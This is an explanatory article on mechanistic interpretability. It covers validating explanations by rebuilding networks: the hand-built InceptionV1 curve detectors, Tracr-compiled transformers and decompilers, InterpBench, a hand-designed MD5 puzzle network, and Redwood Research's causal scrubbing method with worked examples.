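# Rebuilding a network from its explanation as the standard of mechanistic understanding

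## What does it mean to rebuild a network from its explanation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes what it does. Engineers design the training process, but training sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, and the network works whether or not anyone understands them. Interpretability researchers examine the trained network and describe the procedure they believe they have found. These descriptions can be convincing but wrong, so the field needs ways to check them. One way is reconstruction, which means building a working system from the explanation and checking that it behaves as the original network does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists reconstruction among six ways to validate an explanation, on the grounds that someone with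 a sufficient explanation should be able to build replacement parts for the network.

### A curve detector written by hand

Their example comes from *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), which studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. InceptionV1 consists of layers of neurons, units that each output a single number. About ten neurons in one early layer respond to curved edges. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had already described these neurons. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

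The explanation is roughly that the network detects curves in stages. The earliest layers detect short edges at various angles. Later layers combine the edges into lines and small curves, and then combine those into full curves, through the connection strengths between neurons. For example, a later neuron that detects an arc has strongly positive connections to an earlier, simpler curve detector at the positions along that arc, so a piece of curve at one of those positions increases the later neuron's activation. The curve detectors for other orientations use the same pattern of connections, rotated.

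The team used this account to do what *Zoom In* calls a clean-room reimplementation, a software engineering term for writing a program from a description without copying the original code. They did no training. A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, according to Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. The natural circuit has some 50,000 parameters, by interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's count in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems for the field. A small program can fill in so many numbers because most of them repeat one pattern at different angles.

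Cammarata and colleagues then showed both networks artificial curves and recorded how strongly each curve neuron responded. The handmade neurons' responses approximated those of the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

The handmade detectors were less robust than the natural ones, which respond to curves almost regardless of colour and texture. Olah and colleagues also said that the natural circuit contains many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Nanda writes that the team inserted the handmade neurons into InceptionV1 and mostly recovered its original performance, and Sharkey and colleagues also describe a substitution of parts. Neither gives a figure, and Nanda, who warns that image models are outside his expertise, lists how much performance can be recovered as an open problem. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse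 autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into a larger number of separate components. She found additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the known family and that nobody could see by examining single neurons. A rebuild can therefore match every neuron its makers set out to copy and still miss parts of the mechanism they had not noticed.

### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

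A weight is a number set during training that stays the same for every input. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes internally for a particular input. Anyone with a copy of the network can read both exactly, so the difficulty is in interpreting them.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across an image. Most later work concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the calculation step by step. The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds something to it. Leaving aside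 a rescaling step, one layer does this at each position:

x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. To update position *i*, a head gives every position *j* up to and including *i* a share *a*(*i*, *j*), with the shares adding up to one, and then computes

head output at *i* = sum over *j* of *a*(*i*, *j*) · x(*j*) · W

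where W is a table of weights belonging to that head. The shares themselves depend on how well something the head looks for at *i* fits something it finds at *j*. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; Ferrando and colleagues call it the feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by one table of weights, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second table to get back to the stream's original size. After the last layer, a final table turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

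Because every part adds its output to the others', a researcher can write the final scores as a sum of contributions from each head, each MLP layer and the original token. A natural question is what happens to the scores when one contribution is removed.

A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that researchers think represents one property of the input, such as a curve at a given angle. Single neurons sometimes serve as features, but often they do not. For example, Olah and colleagues show a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour.

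Researchers test such a claim by intervening, which means deliberately changing an activation or weight and observing the effect. The most common intervention is ablation, which overwrites an activation with zero, its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or its value on a different input (resample ablation). Sharkey and colleagues give an example of resample ablation. A researcher gives a language model the prompt "the capital of France is" and overwrites one of its activations with the value from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The swap can't reveal information the prompts share, such as that the answer must be a city. The choice of replacement value therefore determines which parts of the mechanism an experiment can detect.

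### Three ways to get a working copy

Cammarata and colleagues set every weight of their curve network by hand. Much of the work that reports recovering a network's behaviour uses other methods, and the choice of method affects how strongly a match in behaviour supports the explanation.

Suppose a team writes the new system from scratch. Every number in it then traces back to the explanation. Where the explanation has a hole, the builders must either leave something out or guess, and the omission has a chance of showing up as a difference in behaviour, as it did with colour and texture. This is reconstruction in the full sense, because the explanation does all the work. (Compiled transformers, whose weights a computer derives from a known program, involve the same step from description to weights, but their makers start from the program and not from a trained network.)

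An easier procedure keeps the original network and disables whatever the explanation omits. The researcher names a circuit, leaves its weights as trained and ablates the rest. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is enough to produce it. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes the usual way of validating circuits as isolating a subgraph of the network and measuring how ablations affect some metric of the behaviour. But this test uses only the explanation's list of parts to keep, so the researcher doesn't have to understand what the weights in those parts do. A researcher who claims that a certain attention head copies a person's name from earlier in the sentence would get the same score as one who claims only that the head matters for unknown reasons, because both would run the same ablated network.

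Other researchers train a substitute to imitate the original. They choose a form that they expect to be easier to read and let an optimisation procedure set its parameters. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build replacement models this way, swapping a language model's MLP layers for trained components that are more readable. A trained substitute can match the original very well, but researchers can build it without knowing how the original works. They must then try to explain the substitute, and they may fail. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, discuss distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. By their account, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed versions were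 not "in any meaningful sense human understandable".

Most of the evidence on how far explanations reach nevertheless comes from ablation and from trained substitutes, mainly because writing a system by hand takes so much labour. It requires a value for every weight. The curve work covered ten neurons and was expected to take a week, but it took months. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 neurons quite well, and added that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. Ablation requires a list of parts and imitation requires computing time, so both can be run on language models far too large to write by hand. Both also produce a score, but they support narrower conclusions. A successful ablation locates the behaviour in certain parts, and a successful substitute shows that a different and perhaps more readable system can compute nearly the same thing.

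### What has to match

A claim that the copy behaves like the original also needs a statement of which behaviour the builder compared, and on which inputs.

The least demanding test is to compare outputs on a sample of inputs. A researcher runs both systems on a few thousand texts or images and reports how often, or how closely, they agree. The sample can miss rare cases. Even after seven lines of evidence about the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues did not rule out a second, rare kind of image that makes the neurons fire.

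One can instead require the same output on every input in some domain. Sharkey and colleagues come close to this when they define understanding a network partly as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs". Whether anyone can check this depends on the size of the domain. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, as Lillicrap and Kording note, and a computer can go through them all. Go has more than 10^(10^48), and the set of possible photographs or paragraphs is also far too large to list, so showing agreement on every input in these domains requires a mathematical proof.

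An explanation can reproduce a network's outputs perfectly and still be wrong about how the network computes them. A small transformer trained on modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face) learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. A programmer who didn't know this could write the ordinary remainder calculation in one line and match a perfectly trained network on every sum. To find out that this line doesn't describe the network's method, one has to compare intermediate values, called activations. The curve experiment made this kind of comparison, since curve neurons are in the middle of InceptionV1. But an explanation is usually less detailed than the network, so it can be tested only on the intermediate values it mentions.

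Intermediate values can also agree by accident. A substitute might compute the right number at the right moment and then not use it. To check for this, we can change a value in the original, make the corresponding change in the copy, and see whether both outputs shift in the same way. Olah's slides report that when the team removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks from the original InceptionV1, the network misclassified animals that faced right. If a rebuilt InceptionV1 still classified those animals correctly after losing its corresponding part, it would be using a different mechanism. This comparison demands the most from an explanation, because it requires a mapping between the parts of the copy and the parts of the original.

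### Copying the weights

Copying a network's weights into a new file takes almost no effort, and the copy passes all of these comparisons. It gives the same output on every input, computes the same activations and responds identically to every intervention, but whoever made it has learned nothing about how the network works. Lillicrap and Kording start from this situation. The owner of a trained network has all its weights and elementary operations, which are in a sense a complete description, yet cannot explain how it distinguishes cats from dogs. Any standard based on reconstruction must therefore restrict what counts as an explanation, as well as require a match.

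The restriction they propose is compactness, which they consider necessary for meaningful understanding, at least so far. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, and a person can hold them in mind. Requiring compactness rules out the copied file, but it is not enough, since a distilled network is more compact than its original and may be just as unreadable. The code that trained the network is even more compact, at a few pages, and anyone who runs it on the same data gets a working system. Lillicrap and Kording value this kind of recipe and conclude that people best understand networks through their learning rules. But such a recipe explains how the network came about and does not answer the question about the cat and the dog, which is the one researchers in mechanistic interpretability ask. The field also has no agreed rule for what would answer it. *There Will Be a Scientific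 Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

Lillicrap and Kording also doubted that a large trained network has a compact account. Much of what such a network stores is facts about the world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones. No short rule generates those facts. They did allow that people might one day write powerful networks directly in an intermediate language, without training. The Python program behind the handmade curve detectors does this for one small piece of one network. That piece was easier to write in one respect, because a curve at one angle is a rotated copy of a curve at another, and facts about balloons have no such symmetry.

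## What can be learned from transformers compiled from known programs?

For small tasks, people can already write a transformer in an intermediate language of the kind Lillicrap and Kording imagined. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced this language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program describes a calculation using only steps that a transformer can carry out, and a later tool, Tracr, turns such programs into weights. Because the explanation of the resulting network is known from the start, researchers can check whether an interpretability method finds it.

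### The operations of RASP

A RASP program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their positions (counted from 0), and builds further sequences of the same length.

An element-wise operation applies a function at every position separately. For example, it can test whether each token is an "x". It corresponds to the MLP layer in a transformer.

To move information between positions, a program uses select and then aggregate. Select compares every position with every other under some condition, such as "is at or before", and produces a table of yes and no entries. Row *i* of the table shows which positions *i* will read from. Aggregate then averages a sequence of values *v* over those positions:

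result(*i*) = (sum of *v*(*j*) over the positions *j* selected for *i*) / (number of positions selected for *i*)

If the values are 10, 20 and 30 and a row selects the first two, aggregate returns their average, 15. Together, select and aggregate correspond to an attention head. Select sets the shares *a*(*i*, *j*), which are equal for all selected positions and zero for the rest, and aggregate computes the weighted sum. To reverse a sequence of *n* tokens, a program selects position *n* − 1 − *i* for each position *i* and aggregates the tokens. Each row selects only one token, so the average is that token.

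Each aggregate step needs a head in a later layer than the steps it depends on, so a programmer can count how many layers and heads a program requires. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks. The best of four runs reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven of them. With one layer fewer, average accuracy at reversing sequences fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. Accuracy at sorting barely fell, apparently because the smaller network had learned to count how often each token occurs, while the RASP program compares tokens with one another. A RASP program therefore shows one way a transformer can do a task, but a trained transformer may do it differently.

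### How Tracr turns a program into weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out the layout of the transformer for a given program but did not produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that does. It works in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph, with the tokens and positions as starting points and one node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each node can take. The vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite, so this list is finite too.
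3. It translates each node into a piece of a network. An element-wise operation becomes an MLP block, and a select with its aggregate becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the pieces to layers, so that everything a piece depends on comes earlier. The assignment follows rules of thumb and sometimes uses more layers than necessary.
5. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves them through the whole network.
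6. It writes out the weight tables in the format of a standard transformer, though one without the usual rescaling step.

Tracr stores a categorical variable, such as the token, using one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. It stores a numerical variable as the value of a single dimension.

These choices determine the weights. When the input and output are both categorical, the MLP block is a lookup table. When they are numerical, the block's first weight matrix sorts the input into narrow ranges, and the second assigns an output to each range. In an attention head, one set of weights scores pairs of positions, giving a high score to every pair that meets the select condition. A second set reads the value to be averaged from one dimension and writes the result to another.

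### One program, layer by layer

The main example in *Tracr* computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x". With some variables renamed, the program is:

```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(positions, positions, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Six identify the token (a, b, c, x, padding, or a start marker that precedes every input), five identify the position, and one always holds 1. The last two hold `is_x` and `fraction`. The model has two layers, each with an attention step followed by an MLP step. On the input x a c x, the steps write the following into the residual stream:

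| Step | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | token x, position 0 | token a, position 1 | token c, position 2 | token x, position 3 |
| Attention 1 | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| MLP 1 | is_x = 1 | is_x = 0 | is_x = 0 | is_x = 1 |
| Attention 2 | fraction = 1 | fraction = 1/2 | fraction = 1/3 | fraction = 2/4 |
| MLP 2 | no change | no change | no change | no change |

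When the second attention step handles the token c, it gives a raw score of 1 to positions 0, 1 and 2, which are at or before c. It gives 0 to position 3 and 1/2 to the start marker. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100, and the head turns them into shares by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. Each selected token contributes *e*^100 to that total and the start marker only *e*^50, which is negligible by comparison, so the three selected tokens get a third each. The head then averages their `is_x` values, 1, 0 and 0, to get 1/3. The start marker matters only when the condition selects nothing, since the shares must still add up to one.

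Half of the model's steps, the first and the last, do nothing because a standard transformer layer runs attention before the MLP, but this program needs an MLP first.

Multiplying the scores by 100 also limits what a single head can select. Suppose a programmer wants every position that meets condition A or condition B. Adding the two scores gives 2 where both hold, 1 where only one holds and 0 elsewhere, and multiplying by 100 then suppresses the 1s along with the 0s. Lindner and colleagues proved that no choice of weights avoids this in general. They had to rewrite a few programs for reasons like this, but they compiled a program for every task in *Thinking Like Transformers*.

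### Testing methods against a known answer

Researchers know exactly which parts of a compiled model carry out its program, so they can mark the output of an interpretability method as right or wrong. Methods for finding circuits have scored very well. One such method is ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It works backwards from a network's output and removes each connection if removing it changes the output by less than a set amount. On two Tracr models, one that computes the fraction of x's and one that reverses a list, ACDC recovered the exact circuits, which have 10 and 15 connections.

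The pruning method in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) also recovered two Tracr circuits perfectly. A different pruning method in *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found every neuron in the circuits for four string functions. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an ROC AUC of 1.0 for its method on four Tracr tasks. This means that in each task, the method ranked every part of the true circuit above every part outside it. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

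Even when the program is known, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares two answer keys for the same Tracr models, one listing the connections that matter under zero ablation and the other listing those that matter under resample ablation. A connection that carries the same value on every input can appear in the first list but not the second, because resampling replaces that value with an identical one. Three discovery algorithms scored perfectly when they used the same ablation as the answer key, but could score lower when they used a different one.

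### Recovering the program

Rebuilding a compiled model from scratch requires its program, not just its circuit. Two projects trained neural networks to recover programs from weights.

In the Cambridge master's thesis *Inverse Tracr*, Baker (2023) noted that a fixed procedure could undo Tracr's steps but would be of little use on networks trained in the usual way. Baker hoped that a learned decompiler would transfer better to those networks. Baker generated about 900,000 random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained a 774-million-parameter network to predict each program from its compiled weights. On held-out programs, the decompiler got 73% of tokens right but only 0.4% of programs entirely right. It often missed element-wise operations that Tracr had merged into a single MLP layer. The scoring was also strict, because one missing line puts every later line out of place.

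Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, had their decompiler write programs one token at a time, so that each prediction could depend on the earlier ones. They trained it on about 533,000 programs and tested it on 1,000 new ones. It reproduced 26% of them exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original program. In one case, the original and the output differed only in that one took the absolute value of a count and the other replaced negative values with 0. Counts are never negative, so the two programs always gave the same result.

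If the standard is matching outputs, the higher figure is the relevant one. But matching outputs is easier than it may seem, because random programs often do the same thing. About 60% of the programs Thurnherr and Riesen sampled from their dataset gave the same outputs on 1,000 inputs as at least one other program, although only about 5% had identical code. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiled. Even a correct program of 5 to 12 lines could take a person several minutes to understand.

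### Why compiled models may be too easy

Most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and every variable has its own dimension. Trained networks appear to represent more features in the residual stream than it has dimensions by letting features share directions, which researchers call superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue that these differences threaten any evaluation that relies on Tracr models. A method might succeed on them because little happens outside the circuit. Lindner and colleagues largely agree and recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

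Training also doesn't reliably find the program a person would write. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, reverse them, or swap the two letters. RASP programs of a few lines can do each of these tasks regardless of length. Networks trained on strings of 31 to 40 letters were accurate at those lengths, but their error rates approached 100% soon after the length passed 40. When copying and swapping, they mostly produced the right letters but stopped too early.

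Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing them. They froze all the compiled weights and trained one extra matrix, which squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions whenever a layer writes to it and expands it again whenever a layer reads from it. The training penalised differences from the original model in the final output and in every layer's output. For the fraction program, 6 dimensions worked essentially as well as the original 14. With 8 dimensions, the variables the program needs mostly kept their own dimensions, while the dimensions for the unused tokens a, b and c disappeared and those for position overlapped.

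Compression was less faithful for a second program, which sorts numbers. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The original stores each number's target position as a category, with one dimension per position, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number. Training changed part of the mechanism even though it penalised such changes, and task accuracy alone would not have revealed this. The program therefore no longer describes exactly how the compressed model works.

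Baker tested decompilers on compressed models as well, and on networks trained from scratch to imitate a compiled model block by block:

| Weights | Program tokens correct | Whole programs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 73.0% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 66.4% | 0.3% |
| Trained to imitate a compiled model | 60.2% | 0.0% |

The training sets shrank as well, from about 900,000 distinct programs to 150,000 and then 71,000, because making these networks takes a lot of resources. Less realistic weights are probably easier to decompile, but the table can't separate that effect from the effect of more data. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) finds that, among transformers trained in the ordinary way, decompilation works mainly on those that generalise to longer inputs.

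### Training a network to follow a known circuit

InterpBench takes a different approach to realism by training all of a transformer's weights from scratch while forcing it to follow a chosen circuit. Gupta and colleagues first pair each attention head and MLP layer of a Tracr model with a counterpart in the new network, which also has extra heads that aren't part of the circuit. They then train the network using a combination of three penalties.

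The behaviour penalty applies when the new network gives a wrong answer. The interchange penalty applies when the two networks give different answers after corresponding swaps in their paired parts. Suppose the input is x a c x, and we replace the output of the Tracr model's first MLP with its value on a a x x. The `is_x` values are now 0, 0, 1, 1, so the model outputs 0, 0, 1/3, 2/4. The new network has to give the same answer after the corresponding swap in its own MLP.

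Unpaired parts can still influence the answer under these two penalties, so Gupta and colleagues add a strictness penalty. They overwrite an unpaired part with its value on another input and penalise the network if its output differs from the correct answer. Without this penalty, parts outside the intended circuit had substantial effects.

The benchmark contains 86 small transformers, 85 of which follow Tracr circuits. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed to explain how a language model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main Tracr-based models until they passed both kinds of intervention test on every validation example, then evaluated them in detail. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. For the fraction program, they compared the distributions of weights in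 one MLP table using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Compared with an ordinarily trained model, the InterpBench model had a divergence of 0.16 and the Tracr model had a divergence of 6.87.

Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits used as the answer key may not be entirely correct. When researchers overwrite the parts outside a circuit one at a time, resample ablation and mean ablation have almost no effect, but zero ablation of some parts has large effects. Gupta and colleagues also regard zero ablation as unreliable, however. Overwriting all the outside parts at once disrupts the models more. In the fraction model, which computes a quantity between 0 and 1, mean ablation of all these parts left no outputs within 0.05 of the correct value and about 84% within 0.25. Gupta and colleagues suggest that so many simultaneous changes push the activations outside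 their normal range, in which case a correct circuit can fail this common test.

On InterpBench, ACDC clearly outperformed Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. Earlier tests that included Tracr models had shown no significant difference between the two. ACDC could not be distinguished from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates the importance of connections from how sensitive the output is to small changes. This ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the models. Training to perfect scores seems to have left the networks with very small gradients, which would handicap Subnetwork Probing. Each model also carries out only one small algorithm, so the results may not hold for language models.

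Compiling known programs can produce many networks that behave alike for different reasons. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first and two rely on counting. From each program they made 100 networks with different weights and architectures, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. They then scored how similar two groups of networks were by how hard it was to tell them apart from their activations. Networks from the same program scored high. The score averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

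### A puzzle network designed by hand

The trading firm Jane Street published a larger, hand-designed network as a puzzle. It released all of the weights and asked readers to work out what the network did. The network took a piece of text, such as "vegetable dog", and returned 0 for almost every input.

The company's account follows one solver, a university student named Alex. All the weights were whole numbers, so Alex could tell that nobody had trained the network. The last two layers turned out to compare 16 computed numbers with 16 stored ones. For a computed number *v* and a stored number *x*, they calculate

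ReLU(*v* − *x* − 1) − 2 · ReLU(*v* − *x*) + ReLU(*v* − *x* + 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The result is 1 if *v* equals *x* and 0 for any other whole number. The network adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it returns 1 only if every pair matches.

Alex then tried to find a matching input by treating the network as a set of constraints. Merging redundant neurons reduced it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solving program still didn't finish. Alex made progress by guessing what the designers would have wanted. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical cycles, which suggested a hash function, a procedure that scrambles an input into a short code and is hard to reverse. Alex fed text into the network, separately computed several common hashes of the same text, and found that the MD5 hash matched the activations in the second-to-last layer.

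Knowing that the algorithm was MD5 was enough to reproduce most of the network's behaviour. A few lines of code that compute MD5 and compare the result with the stored numbers can replace those layers. But Alex had only tested this replacement on examples, and it failed for inputs longer than 32 characters. Alex matched neurons to the variables in MD5 and traced the failure to the first seven layers, which stored the length of long inputs incorrectly. A version of MD5 modified to include the same error agrees with the network on long inputs too. Jane Street, which designed the network, had not known about the error, so its own description of the network was wrong for those inputs. Comparing the network with a standard MD5 implementation exposed the mistake.

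Finding the winning input still required a search, because knowing that a network computes MD5 doesn't make MD5 reversible. The puzzle contained hints that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried combinations from a list of the 10,000 most common words without success, and found the answer with a longer list.

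## How does causal scrubbing test an explanation?

Alex could check the MD5 account against the puzzle network neuron by neuron because people had designed the network and every number in it had a definite role. Researchers who study a trained network usually have only a guess about what some of its parts compute, and they need an experiment that will count against the guess if it is wrong. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an experiment that works for almost any such guess. Redwood wanted a standard test that did not rely on the judgement of whoever had studied the network.

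Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is correct. Suppose a researcher believes that one component of a language model only represents whether a sentence is a question. If so, replacing the component's activation on one question with its activation on another should not harm the model's predictions. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the explanation permits, all in the same run, and measures how much worse the predictions become.

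### Writing the hypothesis down

The researcher first draws the network's calculation as a graph, with a node for each component of interest. They then draw an interpretation graph, which shows a simpler calculation that they believe the network carries out. Finally, they match each node of the interpretation graph to a node in the network's graph. If two nodes are connected in the interpretation graph, their counterparts in the network's graph must be connected too.

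The map gives no rule for turning a value such as "yes, this is a question" into an activation, so causal scrubbing can test explanations too incomplete to rebuild anything from. The network's own weights still do all the computing. The test is nevertheless more demanding than ordinary circuit ablation, because the result depends on what the researcher thinks each part computes as well as on which parts the researcher keeps.

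Researchers may redraw the network's graph as long as the new graph gives the same output on every input. For example, they can split a component's output into the part predicted by a formula and a remainder, and claim that only the predicted part matters.

### The algorithm

Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random. The correct answer for this input is the one that counts.
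2. Look at the parts that feed into the output. For each part that has a counterpart in the interpretation graph, draw a new input on which that counterpart has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the parts that the hypothesis leaves out, draw one input with no restriction and take their activations from it.
4. Move back to each part from step 2, use its new input as the reference, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until reaching the network's input.
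5. Compute the output from this mixture of activations and score it against the correct answer from step 1.

Repeating this many times gives an average score for the scrubbed network. A component that feeds into two later parts can receive a different input on each route, so a single run may combine many inputs. *Causal Scrubbing* proves in its appendix that the algorithm produces the most random mixture of inputs that still gives each node of the interpretation graph its usual distribution of incoming values.

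All the replacement values come from real inputs, so every swap is a form of resample ablation. The team prefers this to replacing activations with zero or an average because calling a component irrelevant means that its activation carries no useful information for the task, not that the network would work without it. The appendix gives an invented example of a network that normally uses a module M2 but switches to a backup, M3, when M2 outputs zero. Zero ablation triggers the backup, so M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling replaces M2's output with a plausible but wrong value, so the backup stays off and performance falls.

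### Loss recovered

The score is usually a loss, a number that is higher when predictions are worse. To put it on a common scale, the team compares it with the loss of the original network and with a scrambled baseline, in which they shuffle the network's outputs among the inputs:

loss recovered = (scrambled loss − scrubbed loss) / (scrambled loss − original loss)

A hypothesis scores 100% if it permits only harmless swaps and 0% if it does no better than shuffling. Scores can also be negative or exceed 100%. Shuffling is a weak baseline because a network that predicts confidently from the wrong inputs does worse than one whose predictions reflect having no information.

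One example is a network that receives three random bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, and computes (*a* XOR *b*) OR *c*. One component computes *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The network outputs 1 if either that component's output or *c* is 1. A researcher understands the XOR component but believes that *c* is irrelevant. The loss is the share of runs in which the output differs from the original network's output on the reference input, so the original network's loss is 0.

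Suppose the reference input is *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 0, for which the network outputs 0. The algorithm can take the XOR component's activation from any input where *a* and *b* are equal, such as *a* = 0 and *b* = 0. This swap doesn't change the output, because the component does compute XOR. But the algorithm also takes *c* from an unrestricted input, and if the new *c* is 1, the output changes to 1.

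Resampling *c* changes the output only when the XOR component is 0, which happens half the time, and the new *c* differs from the old one, which also happens half the time. The scrubbed loss is therefore 1/4. For the baseline, the network outputs 1 on six of the eight possible inputs, so its outputs on two unrelated inputs differ with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. This gives

loss recovered = (3/8 − 1/4) / (3/8 − 0) = 1/3

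The researcher has correctly described the network's main component, and the scrubbed network gives the right output three times out of four, but the hypothesis recovers only a third of the loss. If the researcher had wrongly assumed that the component ignores *b* and resampled *b* instead, the output would also change in a quarter of cases, and the hypothesis would again recover a third of the loss. The researcher can therefore tell from the percentage that something is missing, but not what.

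### Induction in a small language model

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, one of two case studies by Redwood's team, applies the method to a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Induction here means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, the model receives "Dursley" as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If a passage has already mentioned the name, an induction head helps predict "ley" after "Mrs. Durs".

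The standard account involves two heads. A head in the first layer adds to each token some information about the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current token, and copies that earlier token into the prediction.

The team found two induction heads and chose a set of predictions for which induction is often useful. Giving these two heads an unrelated text, while the rest of the model ran on the original, raised the average loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The team reported the percentage of this 0.053 increase that each hypothesis recovered. Because this baseline leaves the rest of the model intact, these percentages are not comparable with ones based on shuffled outputs.

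An attention head uses a query, which encodes what the current position is looking for, keys, which earlier positions offer for comparison, and values, which the head copies from the positions it attends to. In the standard account, queries and values come directly from the tokens, and keys come from the first-layer head that looks one token back. Testing these claims separately recovered 51% for queries, 79% for keys and 90% for values. Testing them all together recovered 35%. The team then revised the hypothesis four times:

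| What the induction heads use, according to the hypothesis | Recovered |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 35% |
| Also the average attention that all first-layer heads pay to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens when forming queries and keys | 76% |
| Also the full output of four first-layer heads when forming queries and keys | 91% |
| As in the 76% version, but treating three heads as if they always attended to the current token when forming queries | 86% |

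The change to three tokens reflects a plausible refinement of the mechanism, in which induction heads respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match. The 91% version scores best, partly because it leaves four heads unexplained. The team preferred the 86% version because it is more specific about three of those heads. These three mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token, which have the same content as the token itself, so treating the heads as if they attended only to the current token loses little.

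The low score for the standard account did not surprise specialists. When asked to guess it, some of the researchers who wrote the original paper on induction heads came fairly close. Even the refined hypotheses specify only which routes carry relevant information. In each of them, the interpretation graph is the network's own graph with some connections removed, and every node passes on what it receives. Someone who wanted to write the heads' weights by hand would still have to work out what the heads compute.

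### Balanced parentheses

The other study examined in more detail what the components compute. It used a transformer with three layers of two heads each, trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The transformer classified 99.99% of random strings correctly.

Redwood Research believed the network combined two tests. Two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and begins with an opening one. A third head checks that the nesting depth, read from right to left, never becomes negative. The string "())(" passes the first test but fails the second.

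The team then made more specific claims about where the heads get their information. They proposed that a first-layer head calculates the proportion of opening parentheses and writes it along one direction in the residual stream. They wrote a formula that predicts the head's output from this proportion, and resampled the difference between the formula and the real output. Using the formula left the score at 88%, so the team had something close to a handwritten replacement for this one component.

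| Version tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| The tests the three heads perform | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Also how two heads obtain the count | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Also how the third head obtains the depth | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
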